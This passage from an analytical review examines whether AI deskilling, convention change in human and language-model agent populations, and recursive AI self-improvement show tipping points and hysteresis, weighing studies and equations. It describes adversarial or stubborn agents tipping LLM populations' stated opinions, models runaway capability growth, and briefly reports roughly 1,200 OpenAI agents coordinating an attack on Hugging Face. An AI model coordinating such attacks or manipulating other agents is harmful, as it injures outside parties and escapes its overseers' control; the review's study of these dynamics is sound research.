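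Evidence on skill loss from disuse in general is older and stronger. Krakauer relies on Arthur and colleagues' 1998 meta-analysis of 53 studies, which found almost no loss immediately after training and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then perform at about the 8th percentile of the freshly trained group. In the curves Krakauer fitted to these results, cognitive skills reach half of their eventual decline in about 48 days, and physical skills in about 106. But the people in these studies had stopped using the skill altogether, while someone who drafts with AI and corrects the result still gets some practice.

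### Findings of no harm, and of learning

A second colonoscopy study found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

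| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly after AI. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

This study does not refute the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may dip during AI use and recover afterwards, but they did not measure unaided work during the AI period, so they cannot distinguish this from no loss at all. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the AI and may not have relied on it. The confidence interval for experienced doctors is also wide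 enough to allow a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

Other studies report that people learn from AI. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people in which those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, against 1.85% for those without help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later did better when they worked independently, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

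AI's effect on skills seems to depend largely on whether the tool leaves people something to do. Frigerio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI explanations helped people learn if they had to reach their own decision, while ready-made recommendations improved the immediate decision but led to less learning. In *The Impact of Unscaffolded GenAI Use on Pre-Service Teachers’ AI Readiness*, trainee chemistry teachers who used AI without guidance designed worse lessons than a control group, but the two groups did not differ significantly in critical thinking.

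Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their second experiment. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But people chose how to use the AI, so the comparison is not a fair test of hints. Those who had AI available but reported not using it solved 89%, although neither they nor the control group had received help, probably because more capable or more motivated people chose not to use it.

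If harm builds up with use, longer studies should find worse results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant effect of study duration. This is only weak evidence against accumulating harm, because the analysis covers learning outcomes in general, not just unaided skill.

### Does lower skill lead to more use?

The evidence here is thinner, and much of it concerns a slightly different effect. Krakauer rates the evidence that "reliance breeds reliance" as strong, citing experiments in which people who delegate one task become more likely to delegate the next. In his equations, reliance rises because competence has fallen. The experiments don't show this, because people could keep delegating out of habit even if their skill were unchanged.

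Less skilled people often gain more from AI. In the Norwegian study, only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with it. Frigerio and colleagues cite an experiment in which access to AI improved the short stories of less creative writers the most. A person whose skill declines would therefore have more reason to use AI, but these studies do not show that people use it more for that reason.

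Observations of actual use suggest the same thing but don't prove it. Park and colleagues cite data on GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, in which less experienced developers accepted more of its suggestions, though they may also get simpler tasks, which the assistant handles better. Krakauer describes a vicious circle in which airline pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence and then prefer the autopilot.

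In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, pretest scores did not differ significantly between people who later asked the AI for answers, asked it for hints or did not use it. This is weak evidence against the link, because the pretest had only three easy problems and could have missed real differences in skill.

To test directly whether lower skill makes people more likely to adopt AI, researchers could, for example, give half the participants extra training in a task and then offer everyone an AI tool at a small price. If the untrained half bought it more often, lower skill would be the likely reason. Liu and colleagues came close to this test in their experiments, but they took the AI away and did not offer it again.

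### Is the loop strong enough?

A rough calculation shows how strongly AI use must respond to skill loss for bistability to occur. If use and unaided skill are both measured from 0 to 100, and going from no use to full use eventually lowers skill linearly by L points, then each extra point of use lowers skill by L/100 points. At an unstable equilibrium, that loss must raise use by more than one further point. Each lost point of skill must therefore raise use by more than 100/L points, at least over some range.

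If L is 6, the gap in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, each lost point of skill has to raise use by about 17 points. If L is 21, the relative fall in the Polish colonoscopy study, each lost point has to raise use by about 5 points. In the main example by Frigerio and colleagues, full use eventually destroys all unaided skill, so L is 100 and an increase of just over one point is enough.

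The measured skill losses came after minutes or months of AI use, and years of use might produce larger ones. People might also start using AI much more once they can no longer do a task well. But with losses as small as those measured so far, there would be two stable states only if AI use rose extremely steeply as skill fell, and nobody has measured how steeply it rises. Whether AI use has a fold depends heavily on how much skill people lose in the long run.

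Krakauer grades the evidence for bistability as "moderate; indirect", which looks generous. The grade rests on the vicious circle among pilots, which is evidence of reinforcing feedback but not of two stable states. He also grades as strong the evidence that prior learning determines how much availability a person can withstand. That evidence combines pilots and users of satellite navigation, who lost skill, with abacus experts, who kept theirs. These groups differ in their tools and tasks as well as in prior learning, and none of the studies measured availability on the model's scale.

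### Fitting a model to school test scores

Park and colleagues make the most ambitious attempt to connect a tipping model to data. They first estimated separate forgetting rates for school mathematics, colonoscopy, navigation and aviation. They acknowledge that they chose each rate to match a single observed decline, so they could have found a match whatever the decline had been.

Some of the declines are doubtful. For navigation, the researchers converted a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory into a loss of about 30%, but a correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together, not how much either has changed. For aviation, 38% of pilots failed certain simulator tasks, and the researchers treated this as a 38% loss of average skill.

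Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Park and colleagues fitted their model to 102 scores from 15 countries, with three shared parameters and internet adoption as a stand-in for how much people delegate. The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation. It also does best on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. It scores 521, where lower is better, against 541 for separate straight lines and 547 for exponential decay.

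This comparison may be unfair. Three shared numbers probably can't put both Finland and Indonesia at the right level unless each country's curve starts from its own first score. The paper counts 15 country levels as parameters of the exponential model. Counting 15 starting scores as parameters of the paper's own model would add about 69 to its result and put it last.

Even a perfect fit could not show whether there is a fold. Park and colleagues took delegation from the internet data, so their test leaves out the feedback from skill to use. With delegation fixed, their skill equation has a single stable equilibrium. The fit therefore tests only whether scores fall as internet use rises, and many other things changed in schools over those two decades. The series also ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so it contains almost no use of generative AI.

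The paper also notes that the 5.6% fall in scores is smaller than its model predicts, and counts this as support because simple tools such as calculators should do little harm. Treating a missed prediction as support makes the model hard to test. But the paper clearly states its main limitation, which is that the evidence supports the rates of skill decay, not the existence of two stable states or a critical threshold.

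### What happens after the tool is taken away

Most experiments on AI and skill end too early to show whether a loss lasts. Liu and colleagues tested people straight after removing the AI and say they do not know whether the effect would last even a few hours. They cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting deficit. Jolakoski and colleagues describe an essay-writing study that followed 54 adults over four months, after which 18 volunteers switched between working with and without AI. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that irreversible decline caused by AI is still a hypothesis.

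Park and colleagues see early support for irreversibility in the Turkish school trial. They write that students who kept some practice "recovered fully", while those who delegated everything had persistent deficits. But the two groups were different students using different tools, and the GPT Tutor group largely avoided the loss, so its results are not evidence about recovery.

Even a lasting deficit would not prove hysteresis, because students who skipped a topic will still not know it a month later unless they study it. The relevant questions are whether skill returns when people resume practice and whether they choose to resume it. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, the population stays dependent on AI because people keep choosing it, not because they can no longer learn.

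Taking AI away completely, as most of these experiments do, is therefore a poor test for hysteresis. It forces everyone to practise, so skills could recover fully even if the hysteresis loop were wide. A better test would make AI more attractive for a while, for example through the period of low prices that *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* considers, then return it to its original price or quality and let people choose whether to use it.

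Natural experiments could help. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in 2023, and researchers could compare how heavily Italian users and similar people elsewhere used AI before and after the block. But the block came about four months after ChatGPT's release, so few people could have lost much skill from using it by then, and access returned after only about four weeks. The block is therefore better suited to studying habits than lasting skill loss.

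### Why adoption figures cannot settle the question

AI use has grown quickly. ChatGPT alone has over 900 million weekly users. According to figures cited by Park and colleagues, the share of Copilot's suggestions that developers accepted rose from 30% to 34% over six months.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Late in 2025 it widened the question from use in producing goods and services to use in any business function, so the share of firms answering yes would have jumped even if no firm had changed what it did. Anyone looking for a tipping point in this series has to analyse the data from before and after the change separately, which leaves two short records. A yes-or-no question also counts a firm where one person uses a chatbot the same as a firm where everyone does, so it is a poor measure of how much practice people are losing.

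Even a perfect record of rising adoption would not show whether there is a fold. A smooth rise could come from a single equilibrium that moves up as the tools improve, or from many workplaces that each cross a fold at a different time. A steep rise would not distinguish these explanations either. They would look different if AI became less attractive, for example because prices rose, but so far the figures mostly show growth.

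### The missing experiment

Krakauer proposes testing for hysteresis by giving the same people more and more access to a tool and then reducing it step by step. The steps would have to be long, because with shorter ones the lag between a change in access and the resulting change in skill would be enough to produce a loop. A cognitive skill with a half-life of 48 days needs about 160 days to complete 90% of a change. At that pace, five levels of access on the way up and four on the way down would take about four years, or longer if recovery slows near a fold.

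A faster test would start people from different states. Researchers could teach a new skill to two randomly chosen groups, one without the tool and the other with constant access to it, and then give both groups the same intermediate access for a year. In Krakauer's model, with his standard parameters and access at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, competence settles at 0.99 for people who start out competent and at 0.19 for those who start out dependent. A small study could detect a gap that large, but detecting an effect as small as the one in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues would take about 400 people per group.

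Several details would decide whether the result meant anything:

- Participants must be free to refuse the tool when it is available, because the loop runs through their choices.
- Researchers should pay for correct unaided answers, so that low effort does not look like lost skill.
- Unaided tests should be rare, since every test is also practice.
- A raise-and-lower version needs a comparison group with constant access. The Norwegian doctors all went through the same three phases in the same order, so ordinary learning over time could have hidden a loss.

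An experiment on individuals would test Krakauer's model but not the one by Frigerio and colleagues, in which people copy others who do well. Testing the second model would require randomising whole classes or teams and letting members see each other's results. In either experiment, if two groups' skill levels stayed different for a year under the same conditions, that would be much better evidence of bistability than any available now. If the levels converged, that would count against bistability for that skill at that level of access, though a skill that people forget faster or find harder to relearn might still behave differently.

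## Committed minorities in groups of people and AI agents

Researchers have already run experiments on conventions in whole groups. A convention is a practice that people follow because others follow it, such as driving on the left. It may change if a committed minority follows an alternative whatever the others do. The control parameter is this minority's share of the population, and the state is the share that still follows the old convention.

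### The naming game

In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs and try to agree on a name for something. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) analysed a version with two names, A and B. One agent speaks and the other listens. A speaker who knows both names picks one at random. If the listener knows the spoken name, both agents keep only that name. If not, the listener adds it to memory. Committed agents always say A and never change, while everyone else starts knowing only B.

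An agent who hears A for the first time still remembers B, and usually goes back to B at the next meeting. But agents who know both names say A half the time, which makes others waver too and creates the reinforcing feedback.

Let p be the committed share, a and b the shares of other agents who know only A or only B, and m the share who know both. In a very large population,

da/dt = −ab + m² + ma + (3/2)pm

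db/dt = −ab + m² + mb − pb

The last term, for example, counts agents who knew only B and have just met a committed speaker. One equilibrium is b = 0, where everyone uses A. To find the others, we can again solve for the parameter. With z = √b, the result is

p = 2(1 − z)(z² + z − 1)/(1 + z)

| Committed share p | Agents who know only the old name, stable | Same, unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 38% |
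| 5% | 89% | 45% |
| 9% | 74% | 57% |
| 9.789% | 65% (merged) | 65% (merged) |
| 12% | none | none |

The old convention disappears in a fold at p = 0.09789, when about 65% of the population still knows only the old name. The new name then takes over completely.

The threshold of about 10% depends on the model's rules. If only listeners update their memories, it is about 7%, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives a range of 10% to 40% when some people are more committed than others. The existence of a threshold is less sensitive to the rules than its value is. In *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) varied two of the rules continuously and still found a threshold.

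### An experiment with people

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices and did not know how large the group was. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

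The largest committed minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. In the five groups with minorities below 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. When the minority was 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others were using it, and when it was 31%, all of them were.

People probably needed a larger minority than the naming game predicts because they remember more than their last few meetings. Centola and colleagues assume that people choose the name that would have paid best in their last M meetings, which is the one most of their partners used. Let x be the share of all choices that are the new name. With M = 3, an equilibrium must satisfy

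x = p + (1 − p)(3x² − 2x³)

where the last bracket is the chance that at least two of three partners used the new name. Full adoption, x = 1, is always a solution. The others satisfy x(1 − 2x) = p/(1 − p). The left-hand side cannot exceed ⅛, so they merge in a fold at p = 1/9, or 11%. With M = 12 and ties broken at random, the same method puts the fold at about 24%. A longer memory evens out chance runs of meetings with committed people, so it takes more of them to change anyone's mind.

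In simulations by Centola and colleagues, the tipping point for a committed minority approaches 24.3% of the group in large groups. They estimated the memory length from participants' choices in the same experiment, so the agreement with the observed 25% supports the model less strongly than a prediction made in advance would. They also stress that 25% is not a universal value.

### Experiments with language models

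Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the people with copies of a language model. Each agent's prompt listed the available names, the results of its last few meetings and the payoffs, which were 100 points for a match and −50 for a mismatch. The prompt did not mention a wider population. Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters as names settled on one within about 15 rounds for three of the four models, and the fourth took longer.

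Populations often settled on a predictable letter even when individual agents had no preference. Agents with no history chose Q and M about equally often, but populations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs. The preference emerged as agents reacted to their histories. After failing twice, Llama 3.1 agents that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M chose Q next only 45% of the time.

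The researchers then started populations on one letter and added agents committed to the other. The table gives the smallest number that overturned the convention:

| Model | Agents | To overturn Q, the weaker convention | To overturn M, the stronger convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
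| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed agents, so Q was never a stable state for that model. Some of the other figures may be too high because the groups of 24 had only 30 rounds to complete the change, and a system just past a fold can spend a long time in the bottleneck.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found an even larger asymmetry using equations for large populations of agents. With one DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the population were enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. A critical mass measured for one pair of conventions is therefore a poor guide to the critical mass for any other pair, even with the same model.

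Critics have argued that such results could come from data leakage, meaning that the game was in the models' training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites the collective biases and the tipping points in response. Ashery and colleagues had also found biased agreement when the names were random strings. Leakage would matter more for the claim that agents invent conventions unaided than for the thresholds, since a population that had learned the game in training could still tip.

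### Who meets whom

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They used tables of how four models respond to each possible history instead of querying a model at every step, which let them simulate 10,000 agents in their tests of committed minorities.

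On a network where a few agents have many connections, the median critical share was 3% when the committed agents were the best-connected ones, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they were the least connected. The committed group's share of conversations seems to matter more than its share of the population. By a rough calculation that assumes agents meet in proportion to their connections, the best-connected 2.5% fill about 16% of the places in all conversations, and so do the least-connected 35%.

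When committed agents were placed at random, sparse networks were usually easier to tip. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn the stronger convention among Phi-4 agents was 29% when everyone could meet and 13% when each agent had four fixed neighbours. For GPT-4o, it fell from 17% to 12%. One likely reason is that an agent with a committed neighbour hears the new name in about a quarter of its meetings, however rare committed agents are overall. But for Llama 3.1 the share rose from 24% to 31%, so the effect of the network also depends on the model.

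The threshold can fall further when people meet in groups. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) describes a simulation on a recorded social network in which one committed person among 327 overturned the convention.

### Does the old convention return?

In the naming game, removing the committed minority after the change does not restore the old name. Universal use of A is stable at every p, including zero. An earlier withdrawal can fail, and the equations give the exact condition. With p = 0, subtracting one from the other leaves

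d(a − b)/dt = m(a − b)

so whichever name has more exclusive users gains on the other. If the committed agents leave before A overtakes B, the old convention recovers. Once A has won, restoring B takes a new minority committed to B that exceeds 9.8%. If we count such a minority as negative p, the return fold is at −0.098.

Centola and colleagues did not test whether a change among people continues after the committed minority leaves, because their confederates stayed until the end. Flint and colleagues report that in groups of AI agents, a committed minority can often withdraw once the change is under way.

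De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured the return path directly. They did not use a naming game. In each step, one agent learns how many of the others support each of two opinions and states which one it supports, with no reward for agreeing and no memory of earlier steps. Let y be the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed the same curve, which implies

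dy/dt = tanh[β(y + h)] − y

Here β measures conformity and h the model's own bias. Without bias, there are two stable states if β exceeds 1. With bias, the state that goes against it disappears in a fold when |h| reaches

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, this limit is 0.27. The researchers fitted β and h for each model and pair of opinions, then started populations with about 95% of agents holding the opinion the model is biased against. The formula correctly separated the populations that stayed there from those that went back.

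The researchers also added stubborn agents to populations of 50 and later withdrew them. With 35 stubborn agents, a population of Gemma 3 agents switched from supporting gender self-identification to supporting classification by biological sex, and did not switch back after the stubborn agents left. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect, as the formula predicts for a pair with a single stable state. The researchers then raised and lowered the number of stubborn agents on each side and found a hysteresis loop. Lag alone could produce a loop, but it would not explain why the other two tests agree.

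This is the most complete evidence of a fold in any AI system discussed so far. De Marzo and colleagues write that small numbers of adversarial agents can tip a population, but 35 out of 85 is 41%, a large minority.

### A fold or chance?

The equations for the naming game describe an infinitely large population. In a group of N agents, who meets whom is random, which adds noise with a variance proportional to 1/N. When the committed fraction is below the fold, Kramers' formula predicts that the expected time before the group tips should grow exponentially with N, with an exponent proportional to the distance from the fold raised to the power 1.5. Xie and colleagues found exponential growth, with a power of about 1.65. Above the fold, the time grows only as the logarithm of N, so a group of 10,000 takes about twice as long to tip as a group of 100.

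A small group can therefore tip by chance while its old convention is still stable. In the experiment with people, the difference between 21% and 25% is one person in a group of 24. Centola and colleagues ran each group once, and in their own simulations the threshold fell anywhere between 20% and 30% in runs this short. Their results are consistent with both a fold and noise-induced tipping that becomes more likely as the minority grows. Running many groups of different sizes with the same committed share would help to distinguish the two, because only noise-induced tipping becomes much rarer in larger groups.

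Flint and colleagues found that in small populations of AI agents the critical share can differ a lot from run to run, but in large ones it settles to a fixed value. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that above a certain size, simulations follow equations without noise. Tipping in large simulated populations therefore reflects the loss of a stable state, while the figures for 24 agents may partly reflect chance.

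### The five conditions outside the laboratory

These experiments meet most of the five conditions for a fold because the researchers set them up that way. Groups usually settled, rewards or conformity supplied the reinforcing feedback, and a rival convention provided another state the group could move to. The committed share also didn't depend on the group's state, because the researchers set it and let nobody join or leave the minority. In a real movement, success attracts activists and failure discourages them, so the committed share is partly a result of the change it is supposed to cause. A laboratory threshold also can't be used to predict whether any real minority will grow large enough to reach it.

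Conventions in a coordination game also differ from values and goals, because either name earns the same reward and agents gain by matching their partners. Someone who believes a practice is wrong has a reason to resist it even when everyone else has accepted it. The opinions in the study by De Marzo and colleagues are closer to values, but the agents only had to state them, not act on them.

Each AI population in these studies consisted of copies of one model, and developers have since replaced several of those models. Real populations of agents may mix models, change members and pursue tasks. Passaro and colleagues mention that about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 and coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face. That episode shows that agents can coordinate outside a game, but estimating a critical mass would require many comparable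 populations with different shares of committed agents.

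## The growth of AI capability

AI systems now do part of the research that produces more capable AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A fold is one way this could lead to a sudden runaway. In this scenario, human effort holds AI capability near some level, and AI's growing contribution to research gradually raises that level. When the contribution reaches a critical strength, the level disappears, and capability then keeps growing even if nothing else changes.

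The following equation, which is an illustration and not a published model, behaves in this way:

dx/dt = s − δx + gx²

Here x is capability, s is what human researchers add per unit of time, δ is the rate at which capability decays, and g is the strength of AI feedback. The equilibria are at (δ ± √(δ² − 4gs))/(2g), so the fold is at g = δ²/(4s). With s and δ both equal to 1:

| AI feedback g | Stable equilibrium | Unstable equilibrium |
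|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none |
| 0.16 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.24 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2 (merged) | 2 (merged) |
| 0.26 | none | none |

At g = 0.26, a system that starts at 1.67 takes about 18 time units to reach 3 and less than 4 more to become infinite, about 22 in total. It spends most of that time getting through the bottleneck.

Real quantities don't become infinite, so the equation must be missing a limit. We can add one by replacing gx² with gx²/(1 + x²/10,000), which levels off once x is well above 100. The fold barely moves, but the runaway growth now ends at a stable state of about 2,500. That state lasts until g falls to 0.02, less than a tenth of the value at which the system tipped. With a limit added, the argument therefore predicts a large jump and a wide hysteresis loop.

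### Does capability rest anywhere?

AI capability does not meet the first of the five conditions for a fold, which is that the state settles, because it has been rising for as long as anyone has measured it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. It also cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010.

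In the equation, x can stay close to a resting level only if the decay term pulls it back there, and published knowledge hardly decays. An algorithm described in 2017 works as well today as it did then. This weakens the possible reply that the resting level itself was rising because companies kept hiring researchers and buying chips, so that s increased and x followed.

Without decay, the fold disappears. It is at g = 0.0025 when δ = 0.1, but at δ = 0 the equation becomes dx/dt = s + gx², which has no equilibrium for any positive g. Capability then rises from the start and runs away at every positive g, so no positive threshold separates safe values of g from unsafe ones. Stronger feedback only makes the runaway happen sooner. With s = 1 and a start at zero, it happens after 16 time units at g = 0.01 and after 8 at g = 0.04.

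Chips do wear out, so a stock of computing power could settle at the level where purchases match losses. Cunningham and colleagues describe economic loops in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data. For such a loop to have a fold, an extra chip would have to earn more than the price of its replacement when the stock is within some range of sizes, and less outside that range. A fold seems to me more likely here than in the growth of knowledge, but AI companies currently pay for much of their computing power with investors' money, so their spending is not at equilibrium either.

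### The growth rate as the state variable

A better reply is that the growth rate of capability, rather than its level, is in equilibrium. Capability may always rise, but it could rise at a steady rate until AI feedback disrupts that rate. This reply requires an equation for the growth rate, which can be derived from the model by Cunningham and colleagues.

Let γ be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given capability. Let n be the growth rate of research effort, λ the strength with which effort speeds up discovery, and β the strength with which past discoveries make new ones harder to find. Then

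dγ/dt = γ(λn − βγ)

Unlike the level, the growth rate has a stable equilibrium, λn/β, because progress slows unless research effort keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from past data that λ/β is about 1, with efficiency and research effort both roughly tripling every year.

AI feedback makes research effort grow faster when algorithms improve faster. If each 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by φ%, then n becomes n + φγ and

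dγ/dt = γ[λn − (β − λφ)γ]

With λ/β = 1, the growth rate settles at n/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.5, progress ends up twice as fast as it would be without AI feedback. If φ is 1 or more, which is the paper's condition for what it calls self-sustaining acceleration, the growth rate never settles.

To estimate φ, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The index rises by about 4.5 points when training computation doubles, or 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so φ is 6.5 times the fractional rise in research effort per index point:

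| Rise in research effort per index point | φ | Settled growth rate, relative to no AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 9% | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| 12% | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 14% | 0.91 | 11 |
| 16% | 1.04 | does not settle |

The threshold is about 15% per point, and the paper roughly estimates the actual value at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, later said that AI made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the return per point to be rising. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities and employs two of the paper's economists, describes the calibration as very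 loose and says a substantial acceleration cannot be ruled out.

Even if φ does pass 1, the transition is not a fold, because the settled growth rate increases without limit as φ rises and never meets an unstable equilibrium. If φ falls again, the growth rate returns to the same values. It recovers from disturbances at the rate λn throughout, so any early warning of the threshold would come from the faster growth itself, not from fluctuations.

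A fold needs φ to depend on the growth rate. If φ rises in proportion to γ, the expression in square brackets becomes λn − βγ + cγ² for some constant c, which has the same form as the quadratic illustration and has a fold at c = β²/(4λn). AI feedback would have to get stronger as progress gets faster, not just as AI becomes more capable. Investors might cause this by putting more money into a field that is moving quickly. But fast progress could also weaken the feedback, because researchers would have less time to learn to use each model before the next one arrived. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see data on, among other things, how a company's cost of raising money responds to the capability of its models.

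The acceleration could also end by itself. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step free would double overall efficiency, but any further gains would have to come from the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind because AI is probably better at improving some parts of training than others.

### A reproduction number for improvements

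*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a different threshold. In its model, an improvement in AI makes researchers more productive, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries. The reproduction number R is the first effect divided by the second, counting only gains that survive testing and reach the next generation of models. A small head start grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

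Burtsev describes R = 1 as a stability boundary, but no equilibrium disappears there. The model's equation is

dx/dt = r·f(x)·e^Φ

where r is baseline research productivity, f falls as discoveries get harder, and Φ is the accumulated effect of AI feedback. All three factors are positive until capability reaches the research frontier at x = 1, so there is no resting level below it. If we ignore the delay between an improvement and its effect on research, and hold r constant, then R is above 1 exactly when dx/dt is increasing. R = 1 is therefore the point where acceleration turns into deceleration, or the reverse. Ordinary S-shaped growth, dx/dt = x(1 − x), has such a point at x = ½, and nothing tips there.

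The simulations start at x = 0 and place artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and a far more capable artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. Burtsev chose the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without AI feedback, and describes the results as conditional scenarios, not forecasts. The highest R in each row follows from the paper's formula:

| Feedback strength | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
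|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The outcomes differ enormously, but they change smoothly as the feedback gets stronger. Without the delay, increasing the feedback strength from 2.7 to 3 raises the highest R from 0.95 to 1.06 and shortens the time to AGI from 13.0 to 12.3 years. Someone living through this growth would notice nothing special as R passed 1.

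The delay also limits the growth of a head start to a factor of R per development cycle, however much research people and AI do. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle, the head start can at most double every six months.

Measuring one company at a time could miss the threshold. If three laboratories each had a reproduction number of 0.5 from their own improvements and 0.3 from each of the other two, none would amplify its own improvements, but the group would have a reproduction number of 1.1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, an open network of this kind gets from AGI to ASI faster than a set of closed laboratories, even though each member does less research.

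### Infinite growth needs ever shorter cycles

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks under what conditions capability would reach infinity at a finite date. If capability A grows at the rate dA/dt = f(A), then f must be positive at every level above the starting point, and the total time to pass through all those levels, ∫ dA/f(A), must be finite. Growth can be faster than exponential without meeting the second condition. For example, if f = A·log A, capability grows as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every date.

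A fold can affect whether the first requirement is met, because capability that starts below an equilibrium cannot grow past it. In the quadratic illustration, f is negative between 1.67 and 2.5 when g is 0.24 and positive everywhere when g is 0.26, so crossing the fold removes this barrier to growth. But f can also be positive without crossing a fold, as it is when knowledge does not decay, and Ord's analysis works equally well in that case.

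Ord's main point is that in practice AI improves in cycles, because a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help with the next one. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount of capability, so capability cannot become infinite by that date, however large the improvements are.

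Whether a resting level disappears is a separate question from whether growth becomes infinite, as the quadratic illustration shows. If capability changes only once per time unit (one cycle), by the amount the equation gives, the equilibria and the fold stay where they were. At g = 0.26 and starting from 1.67, capability in this stepwise version is about 5 after 22 cycles, by which time the continuous version has already become infinite. The stepwise version passes 300,000 after 27 cycles and 25 billion after 28, but it is finite after any number of cycles.

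Reaching infinity in a finite time requires cycles that shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into four years. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, no finite period is long enough for all of them, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. Ord thinks cycles are very unlikely to become arbitrarily short. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades.

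If cycle time can't fall below some minimum and each cycle brings the same percentage gain, Ord expects slow exponential growth to give way to fast exponential growth, and eventually to a plateau. A graph of the growth rate would show a low level, a steep rise and a high level, much like a record of a system crossing a fold. But there would be no hysteresis, because the growth rate would follow directly from the cycle time and would fall again if the cycles got longer. Ord adds that growth doesn't have to be explosive to be dangerous, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

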